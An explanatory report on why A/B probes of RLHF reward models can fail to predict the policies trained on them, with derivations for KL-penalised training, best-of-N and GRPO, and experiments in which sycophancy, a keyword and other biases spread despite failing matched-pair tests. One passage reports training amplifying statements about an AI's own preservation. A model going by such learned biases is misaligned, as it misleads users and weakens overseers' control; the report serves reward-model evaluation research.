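# Why reward-model probe results may fail to predict the behaviour of policies trained on them

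## Reward models, policies and the step from one to the other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

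Because the reward model is separate from the policy, anyone can test it before training the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the benefits of splitting the process in two. A common test gives the reward model two responses, one with a flaw and one without, and records which scores higher. Even if the reward model scores the flawed response lower in most controlled comparisons, the policy can still end up with more of the flaw than it had before training, so the test can't guarantee that training will remove the flaw or avoid adding to it.

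### Learning a score from comparisons

People give poorly calibrated marks when they have to put a number on an answer, and comparing two answers takes them less effort. Most preference data therefore consist of choices: a labeller sees a prompt x with two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it for language models as

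P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where r(x,y) is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the first response scores 1.5 and the second 0.5. Then exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks the first is 4.48/6.13, or 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller picked the first response, this loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap between the scores a little. The loss is 1.31 if the labeller picked the second, and a larger update narrows the gap.

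Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 1, the probability at 73% and the loss unchanged. The formula uses only score differences within a prompt, so only those differences can be learned. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy under the training objective described below. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Because the data don't fix a common zero point across prompts, any test of a reward model has to compare responses to the same prompt.

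In practice, developers start from a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes. The datasets can be small. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe many others copied, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Some developers don't train a reward model and instead instruct a language model to grade answers directly. These grades can replace the reward model's scores in training, though they need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

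A preference label also doesn't record why the labeller chose one response over the other. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give the example of a starting model whose confident answers also tend to be correct. Even if labellers reward correctness and every label is right, the reward model can learn to reward confidence, which training then reinforces.

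### From scores to a policy

Training on the reward model alone would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, including strange text that no labeller ever saw. The standard objective therefore has two parts:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the expected reward of responses that the policy π writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, normally the model from which training starts. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would seldom write. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. The weight β sets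 the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref, so 1/β is a natural measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the policy towards high reward.

If one ignores the limits of real networks and real training, the objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every response and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and B scores 2 points higher. With these same scores, the share of B rises from 10% to 23% if β = 2, to 45% if β = 1, and to 86% if β = 0.5.

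The ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward-model score. A response with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero however high its score, and a response that is common under π_ref becomes rare only if it scores much lower than other responses. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ideal policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore doesn't matter here.

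Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training through the same solution and note that practical algorithms only approximate it. They write β for the inverse of the KL weight, so a large β in their formulas means strong optimisation pressure. In this report, β is always the KL weight.

### How the training works in practice

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to apply optimisation pressure, and it changes no weights. It draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With N = 1 this is the same as the reference policy, and a larger N applies more pressure. If a tenth of the responses have some feature and those always outscore the rest, best-of-16 returns one of them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If the reference policy never produces the feature, best-of-N won't either,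 however large N is.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on RLHF, changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. Standard implementations then apply the KL penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word). A separate network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that actually followed minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

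The "proximal" in PPO refers to a limit on each step. PPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the response was sampled. With the limit at 20%, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was at sampling. Lambert writes that developers usually take one to four steps on a batch before sampling new responses.

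Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In GRPO, four responses with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Rewards of 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.06 give the same four advantages. The size of a reward gap on an outside test pair is therefore a poor guide to how strongly GRPO will update the policy. The update depends on how a response's reward compares with those of the other responses the policy sampled for the same prompt. A flawed response that scores above its group's mean gets a positive advantage, even if a clean response that the policy didn't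 sample would have scored higher.

*DeepSeekMath* kept a KL penalty, with β at 0.04, but put it in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off entirely when training for reasoning, where a program can often check the final answer and supply the reward. As β approaches zero, the exact solution puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. In a real run, only factors such as the step size, the clipping and the number of steps then limit how far the policy moves, so β doesn't measure how strongly the run optimises the reward.

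Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the exact solution to express the reward as β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

### Whose responses

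PPO and GRPO learn from on-policy responses, which are sampled from the policy being trained. Off-policy responses come from other sources, such as people, other models or the designers of a test. Whether a response is on-policy therefore depends on which model is being trained.

A test set can also stop being on-policy as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One sampled the solutions from the starting model, and the other sampled them from the current policy. The two versions performed about equally early on, but the version with fresh samples later pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the current policy resembling the starting model at first and then writing increasingly different text. The experiment concerned training data, not tests of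 a reward model, but the same drift makes a test set sampled from the starting model less representative of the policy's outputs as training continues.

Developers use the term "on-policy" more loosely for preference data. Lambert notes that they apply it to a set of comparisons when some of the responses come from the model they are about to train and the rest come from a larger pool of models. Reward models often learn from public comparison sets that contain no responses from the model about to be trained.

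### The probe and the inference

The test described at the start is an A/B probe. It gives a reward model two responses to the same prompt, one with a flaw and one without, and records which scores higher. (In this field, "probe" can also mean a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but an A/B probe doesn't involve one.) In a good probe item, the two responses are a matched pair, meaning that they differ only in the flaw, as far as possible. To test for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, a designer might write a prompt in which the user states a false belief, then two replies of similar length and tone, one that corrects the belief and one that goes along with it.

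The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy on it and look at what the policy does. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive, and the expense is the main reason people run probes instead. Casper and colleagues point out that this method is also noisy, because the result depends on the choice of algorithm, the amount of compute used and other settings. A bad policy therefore does not prove that the reward model is bad.

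Probing a reward model takes far less work than training a policy on it. *DeepSeekMath* had about 144,000 training questions and sampled 64 responses to each question it used, so a single pass over the set would require generating and scoring about 9 million responses, as well as updating the policy along the way. A probe with 1,000 pairs needs 2,000 scores and can be finished in a morning, while there is still time to fix the reward model.

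Probes also fit existing practice, because researchers evaluate reward models mainly by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. An A/B probe measures ranking accuracy for a single flaw. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes the popularity of ranking accuracy largely to the fact that it requires only preference labels and no access to the true quality of an answer.

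A probe showing that a reward model penalises X is not enough to infer, as people do, that the policy trained on it will not do X. In the exact solution above, the trained policy depends on the score of every response that the reference policy might write, weighted by how likely that policy is to write it. A probe item supplies two of those scores, often for responses that the policy would never have written, and none of the weights. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the general result that measures computed on fixed test pairs "can be improved as predictors but do not determine policy outcome".

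That leaves room for a probe to be a useful predictor, and whether it is one depends on five assumptions.

1. The pair isolates X, so that the score difference comes from the flaw and not from length, tone or anything else that changed along with it.
2. The reward model also penalises X in the responses that the policy itself writes, which does not follow from the first assumption: Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that four reward models which preferred keyword-free answers in matched pairs still raised the keyword's frequency when used for best-of-N.
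3. The policy produces clean alternatives often enough for training to find them and reward them.
4. The scores hold up under optimisation, although reward models tend to be inaccurate on unfamiliar text and, as Casper and colleagues warn, unfamiliar text is just where the policy will learn to go.
5. Nothing else in training produces X, whether a second reward, an earlier stage of training or a bias of the original model that persists through RLHF.

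## Building an A/B probe and reading its result

To build an A/B probe, a designer chooses a flaw, makes the pairs, scores both sides and summarises the score differences. Choices at any of these steps can change the result for the same reward model. For instance, four recent reward models penalise longer answers in one kind of test and favour them in another.

### Choosing the flaw

Probes that share a name such as "sycophancy" can test different behaviours. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model switches to a wrong answer when the user suggests it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that a language model rewrote to validate the user's view and mirror the user's wording. A reward model could pass either test and fail the other.

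Designers usually start with features known to correlate with preference labels. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) names length, formatting and sycophantic phrasing. Length correlates with these labels because annotators often follow instructions to choose the more informative response, which tends to be longer.

Flaws found in one reward model may not appear in another. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open-weight reward models and found that their value biases varied with the language model each one started from.

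### Three kinds of pair

A template is a fixed sentence with slots. To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues put "I think the answer is" and a suggested answer after a question. The reward model then scores two responses, "The answer is" followed by the suggested answer and "The answer is" followed by a different one. The responses have the same form and nearly the same length, so little besides the answer can explain a score difference. But chat models seldom write such bare replies.

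A designer can also have a language model add the flaw to a full response or remove it from one. This gives more realistic text and keeps the topic and most of the content. Or the designer can collect existing responses, label each as flawed or clean, and compare the scores of the two groups.

| Kind of pair | Held fixed | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Wording, format and most of the length | The slot, though the text is unlike ordinary responses |
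| Rewritten response | Topic and most of the content | Anything else the rewriter changes, such as typos, fluency or length |
| Natural responses sorted by label | Only the prompt, if the designer matches on it | Everything that tends to accompany the flaw in real text |

A probe's result can reverse depending on whether it uses edited or unedited responses. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, and measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one. With the padded solutions, one model from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81% to 56%. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark when they wrote, fell from 75% to 68%. All four of the newer models they tested lost accuracy, so all four appear to penalise length. Yet the same models' scores rose with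 length on the benchmark's own responses, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47.

Both results can be true. Padding adds words but no information, while a naturally long response often contains more information. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, whose scores have no common zero point. A developer who ran only the padded pairs would conclude that the reward model discourages long answers, but that may not hold for the long answers a policy writes.

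Some flaws depend on the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) varies demographic details irrelevant to the task and compares the responses to both versions under the same prompt, which avoids the zero-point problem. It also finds that forced-choice benchmarks for this kind of bias miss failures that appear only in open-ended responses. Templates may also miss such failures.

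### Rewriting twice

Language models usually change more than the instruction asks. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o corrected typos in nearly every text it rewrote, whatever the instruction. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the combined effect of the flaw and the corrected typos.

They showed the error with a feature that should not affect the score, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. By this comparison, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points.

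The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that starts with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. The difference between the two corrected versions is therefore zero, which is the right answer. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the labelled originals both drifted further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

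For a flattery probe, the steps would be:

1. Take an ordinary response and have a language model add flattery.
2. Have the same model remove the flattery from the result.
3. Score the two rewritten versions against each other and leave the original out.

Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right average under two assumptions: the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they add to the score independently of the flaw. Flattery may not meet the first assumption, because adding compliments makes a response longer and removing them makes it shorter, so the length difference remains after both rewrites. A designer can check for this with a third version that has a neutral sentence in place of the compliment.

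Reading a sample of the pairs catches other problems. For example, GPT-4o, when asked to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, wrote "annoyingly the same size". The instructions need checking too. The appendix to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* prints the instruction for removing agreeable language where the one for removing list structure should be. This may be just a copying error, but if the experiment used that instruction, both sides of the structure pairs could have kept their lists. Better pairs need not be expensive, as Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

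On several leading reward models, the paper's method found much smaller effects of length than comparing labelled responses did. The paper suggests that much of the reported length bias may come from how it is measured. It also says it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a policy trained on that model.

### Finding flaws nobody thought to test

A probe can only find a flaw that its designer thought of, and few designers would have written a test for redundant spacing. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

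In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do this kind of search. The model reads two responses to the same prompt and proposes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher, such as restating an equation before solving it. A second language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers then trained the first model further with DPO, using the passing and failing proposals as preference data.

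Testing in both directions guards against part of the rewriting problem. A rewriter that polishes everything would tend to raise the score both times, so the proposal would fail on removal. For one reward model, FsfairX, the best explainer's proposals passed both tests 48% of the time, against 36% for GPT-4o. If the scores moved up or down at random, 25% would pass. A plausible explanation of why one response beat another therefore still needs a test.

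From 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues arrived at six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's own details
- adding neighbouring topics
- firmer wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The two responses in a pair can differ by a single word. In one example of firmer wording, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy". Fifty pairs are enough to suggest such biases, but you need a separate probe to measure how large each one is.

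The edits can still mix several changes, even though language models that graded the rewrites for this study gave them more than 9 out of 10 on average. To test whether a reward model favours answers that come before the context, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the top of a muddled reply that mentioned cattle having wings. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the edit also supplied a clear, correct answer that the reply had lacked, so the increase can't all be attributed to the answer's position.

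### Win rates and human preferences

For each pair, the designer subtracts the clean response's score from the flawed response's score:

d_i = r(x_i, flawed_i) − r(x_i, clean_i)

The flawed side's win rate is the share of pairs with d_i above zero. If p is the win rate and n is the number of independent pairs, an approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate of 60%, the interval is about 50% to 70% with 100 pairs and about 57% to 63% with 1,000 pairs.

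Treating any result below 50% as a pass can be misleading, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs from 100 questions by double rewriting. They scored the pairs with four reward models and asked three people to judge each pair.

The reward models were far more tolerant of jargon than people were. Averaged over the four models, the jargon-heavy response won 47.5% of the time, while people chose it in only 20.9% of pairs. Without the human figure, a designer would conclude that the models lean slightly against jargon. The longer response won 60.1% of the time with the models and 33.7% with people. List structure won 89.5% of the time with the models, but people favoured it about as often, so judging by the win rate alone would overstate the models' bias.

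Reward models and humans can have similar average preferences and still disagree on individual pairs. For sycophancy, the reward models' win rate was slightly below the human rate of about 50%. But the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used three language models as judges, which chose the sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The human labels are noisy too, since the three people often split two to one.

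### One reward model, four test sets

The sycophancy results in *One Bias After Another* show how much a win rate depends on the questions. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork models, the Allen Institute's model and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer when the user suggested no answer. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user and counted how often the reward model gave its highest score to that answer instead.

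The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BIG-bench (mixed reasoning tasks). The table gives the caving rates in per cent.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BIG-bench | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 | 55.3 | 58.4 | 68.7 | 63.3 |
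| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 54.5 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |

Skywork-Llama-8B caved on 51.0% of the mathematics questions and 11.7% of the PlausibleQA questions. Chance can't explain the difference. PlausibleQA is the smallest set, with 738 test questions, but even if only half of them passed the filter, the interval around 11.7% would be about 3 points either way. The ranking also changes, since Skywork-Llama-8B had the lowest rate of the five on PlausibleQA but caved twice as often as Skywork-Qwen-8B on the mathematics questions.

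Fein and colleagues don't explain the gap between datasets. One possible reason is that the mathematics answers are bare numbers without working, so the correct one may score only slightly higher than the others, and a suggestion can reverse the order. Another is that some questions pass the filter by luck, since a reward model choosing at random among four options would be right a quarter of the time. The filter also gives each reward model a different set of questions, so the rates in a column are not strictly comparable.

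On questions Skywork-Llama-8B already got right, adding a correct suggestion to the prompt should leave its accuracy at 100%, but accuracy fell to 89.3%. The extra sentence seems to disturb the scores even when it points to the right answer, so part of the caving rate may come from that disturbance.

The pooled rate for Skywork-Llama-8B is 30.8%, plus or minus 0.8 points. That interval covers only the chance variation from drawing more questions from the same mix, not the choice of datasets, which moves the rate by 39 points. A probe result therefore describes a reward model on a particular test set, and a report should name both, along with the template.

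### Win rate and mean gap

A win rate counts a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 10. The reward gap, the mean of all the d_i, reflects the size of each lead. Its approximate 95% interval is the mean ± 1.96 · s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Raw gaps are hard to compare between reward models. For example, on RewardBench 2, preferred responses beat rejected ones by an average of 10.7 points with Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 with AllenAI-Llama-8B. Dividing the gap by a standard deviation, as Reber and colleagues do, helps with such comparisons.

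Suppose a probe has 100 pairs. In 90 of them the clean response leads by 0.5 points, and in the other 10 the flawed response leads by 6. The clean response wins 90% of the time, with an interval from 84% to 96%. But the reward gap is (90 × −0.5 + 10 × 6)/100 = +0.15, so the flawed responses score higher on average. The gap's interval runs from −0.23 to +0.53, so its sign is still uncertain, even though the clean response wins far more often. This uncertainty comes from the ten pairs that the flawed response won, so the designer should read them and look for what they have in common.

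Whether the win rate or the size of the lead is the better guide depends partly on the training algorithm. With GRPO, if a group contains only copies of a pair's two responses, a lead of 6 pushes the policy no harder than a lead of 0.5, so the win rate is more informative. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the size of the lead does affect the policy.

This example uses that solution with β = 1 and assumes that each of the 100 prompts has only its two responses. If the reference policy writes the flawed response half of the time, the trained policy writes it 38% of the time on the 90 prompts and almost always on the other 10. The overall share of flawed responses falls from 50% to 44%, although the reward gap is positive. If the reference policy writes the flawed response only 5% of the time, the trained policy writes it 3% of the time on the 90 prompts and 96% of the time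 on the other 10. The overall share rises from 5% to 12%, although the clean response scores higher in nine pairs out of ten.

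## Scoring the responses the policy itself writes

The responses in a matched pair differ only in the flaw, but those a policy writes during training also differ in other ways. Its flawed responses may be longer, more accurate or better organised than its clean ones, and the reward model gives each response a single overall score. If the flawed responses score higher on average, training makes the flaw more common, even when removing the flaw from any one of them would raise its score.

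### How scores change the share of flawed responses

Shapira and colleagues derived an exact formula for this effect. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, in which the trained policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). Fix a prompt x. Let g(y) be 1 if response y has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of g is the share of flawed responses. Write w(y) for the weight exp(r(x,y)/β) and E_ref for an average over the reference policy's responses. The trained policy's share of flawed responses is then

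E_ref[g·w] / E_ref[w]

The reference policy's share is E_ref[g]. Subtracting it gives

change in share = (E_ref[g·w] − E_ref[g]·E_ref[w]) / E_ref[w] = Cov_ref(g, w) / E_ref[w]

The covariance is positive when flawed responses carry more weight than average. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether the flaw becomes more common. Every term is an average over responses that the reference policy writes, and the formula doesn't include the reason for a high score.

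Let p be the share of flawed responses before training, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights of the flawed and the clean ones. The formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E_ref[w]

When optimisation pressure is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and this simplifies to

change in share ≈ (1/β) · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of flawed responses − mean reward of clean responses)

The last factor is the reward gap, measured on the policy's own responses to one prompt. Under weak optimisation pressure, the flaw spreads if this gap is positive and recedes if it is negative. Under strong pressure, a few very high-scoring responses can outweigh the difference in mean reward and reverse this effect. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that scoring errors among the best responses then cause most of the damage.

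The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the policy's responses always or never contain the flaw. Over many prompts, the relevant quantity is the average of p(1 − p) times the gap, so a large gap adds little to it on a prompt where the flaw almost never appears.

Best-of-N has a formula of the same kind. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. If no two responses tie, the change in share is

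N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

Only the ranking of the responses matters here, not the distance between their scores.

The reference policy's gap describes only the start of training. Shapira and colleagues also prove that, as 1/β rises, the share of flawed responses changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r under the current policy. A gap that starts negative can therefore turn positive as the policy's responses change.

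### A flaw that loses every matched pair and still spreads

Suppose the reward is an answer's quality, minus 0.5 if the answer is flawed. The reference policy writes flawed answers of quality 2 in 40% of samples and clean answers of quality 1 in the other 60%. The flawed answers score 1.5 and the clean ones score 1.

Removing the flaw from a flawed answer raises its score from 1.5 to 2, and adding the flaw to a clean answer lowers its score from 1 to 0.5. The clean version wins every matched pair by 0.5, so the reward model clearly passes the A/B probe. But the on-policy gap is 1.5 − 1 = +0.5, meaning that the flawed answers the policy writes score higher than the clean ones it writes.

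With 1/β = 1, the weights are exp(1.5) = 4.48 for flawed answers and exp(1) = 2.72 for clean ones. The share of flawed answers after training is

0.4 × 4.48 / (0.4 × 4.48 + 0.6 × 2.72) = 52%

| 1/β | Flawed share, exact | Flawed share, weak-pressure formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 83% | 88% |

Other methods also make flawed answers more common. Best-of-4 returns a flawed answer unless all four samples are clean, so when 60% of samples are clean, 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the returned answers are flawed. In GRPO, a group of two flawed and three clean answers gives each flawed answer an advantage of +1.22 and each clean answer −0.82.

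The reward model in this example scores both the flaw and quality correctly. Training with 1/β = 4 raises average quality from 1.4 to 1.83. The flaw becomes more common because the policy's good answers happen to have it. An answer of quality 2 without the flaw would score highest, but the policy never writes one, so training can't reinforce it.

The two tests differ by an amount that one can calculate:

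on-policy gap = effect of the flaw on the responses that have it + lead those responses would have over the clean ones without it

In the example, the on-policy gap is −0.5 + (2 − 1) = +0.5, but a matched pair measures only the −0.5. The quality difference can also be negative. If the flawed answers had quality 1 and the clean ones quality 2, the on-policy gap would be −1.5, and the matched pairs would understate how fast training removes the flaw.

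### An experiment with the correlation built in

Hahm and colleagues built a real policy of this kind. The flaw they trained into it was needless mention of the keyword "AI", a stand-in for something like a brand name or a slogan. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, to give two kinds of answer about equally often when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI, while the other avoided the keyword but told the user to do harmful things.

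About 20% of the prompts in HH-RLHF, the public preference dataset used in the experiment, contain "can you". After fine-tuning, the keyword appeared in 42.4% of answers to those prompts and in 11.8% of answers to the rest.

Hahm and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in place of human labellers. They first tested it on pairs of answers that had similar content and differed mainly in whether they contained the keyword, and it preferred the answer without the keyword in 79.4% of pairs. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the policy's own answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst of each four became a preference pair. The keyword appeared only in the chosen answer in 41.21% of these pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%.

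In most of the remaining pairs, neither answer contained the keyword. When only one answer contained it, that answer won 99.7% of the time. So the same labeller that favoured answers without the keyword in matched pairs almost always chose the answer with it when comparing the policy's own responses.

Human raters showed the same pattern as GPT-4.1. Twenty people recruited online picked the best and worst of four answers for about 1,000 prompts. In 36.05% of cases only the best answer had the keyword, and in 1.31% only the worst did.

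### Best-of-N with reward models that disfavour the keyword

Hahm and colleagues then used each of four published reward models, which had not been trained on the skewed preferences, to score two sets of responses. One set was 1,000 matched pairs written by GPT-4.1-mini. The other was written by the policy itself during best-of-N sampling. The gaps below are the mean score with the keyword minus the mean score without it, on each reward model's own scale.

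| Reward model | Keyword side's win rate, matched pairs | Gap, matched pairs | Gap, policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

All four gaps change sign, and the keyword's share rose with N under all four reward models. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the keyword lowered the score by about half a standard deviation in matched pairs, but among the policy's own responses, those with the keyword scored two standard deviations higher than those without it.

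Each on-policy mean pools answers to different prompts. Answers with the keyword came disproportionately from "can you" prompts, so part of each gap may reflect the prompts rather than the answers. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the rise in the keyword's share is better evidence than the pooled gaps that answers with the keyword outscored those without it.

### PPO with a reward model trained on the skewed preferences

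A reward model that learns from the skewed preferences also has the bias. Hahm and colleagues' reward model scored the keyword side higher in 76.9% of matched pairs, so an ordinary A/B probe of it would have caught the problem that a matched-pair test of the labeller missed.

With this reward model, PPO raised the keyword's share from 19.4% to 100%, as did DPO on the same preferences. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. The policy's win rate against its starting version rose along with the keyword's share, so a developer who watched only the win rate would have seen steady improvement.

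The skewed reward model also affected policies without the built-in correlation. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary chat data, trained reward models for them on the skewed preferences and ran PPO. The keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. The Llama result is weak evidence, since a 4-point difference could be chance with the 500 test prompts of the main experiment.

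The experiments therefore contain two mechanisms. The correlation in the policy's responses was enough with the external reward models, while the bias in the reward model was enough with the ordinary policies, at least for Qwen. Both were present in the main PPO run.

A small share of skewed pairs is enough to bias a reward model. When Hahm and colleagues mixed skewed pairs into the original HH-RLHF data, a 5% share produced about as much amplification under best-of-N as the fully skewed dataset, but a 3% share did not.

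### Weakening and removing the correlation

Hahm and colleagues ran two control experiments in which they varied the difference in quality. For each, they trained a new policy, collected new preferences from it and trained a new reward model on those preferences.

In the weak version, the answers with the keyword were only slightly better. In one example, both answers suggest something risky, but the one with the keyword is a little less harmful. The keyword's share still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% between N = 1 and N = 16. The keyword appeared only in the chosen answer in 22.56% of preference pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.66%. A preference label records which answer was preferred, but not by how much, so a small but consistent advantage can skew the data almost as much as a large one.

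In the other control, both kinds of answer had similar quality, and the keyword's share didn't rise. The keyword appeared only in the chosen answer in 5.74% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 9.21%. With quality similar, the data this time reflected the labeller's dislike of the keyword.

The trigger phrase did not matter. For a policy trained to write both kinds of answer for all prompts, the share of selected answers with the keyword rose from 45.4% at N = 1 to 65.0% at N = 2 and 97.2% at N = 16. If every prompt had the same starting share, the N = 2 figure implies that the answer with the keyword was selected in about nine in ten of the pairs with one answer of each kind.

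The effect extends beyond one keyword. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Nike and statements about the AI's own preservation, and all nine became more common.

### Robust reward models and repeated RLHF

Several methods aim to stop reward models from learning accidental features of the preference data. Hahm and colleagues tried three:

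- InfoRM filters out information about a response that doesn't help predict the preference label.
- WARM averages the weights of several reward models.
- RRM adds training pairs that combine responses to different prompts.

| Reward model | Keyword side's win rate, matched pairs | Gap on policy's own responses, in standard deviations | Highest keyword share in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 2.2 | 100% |
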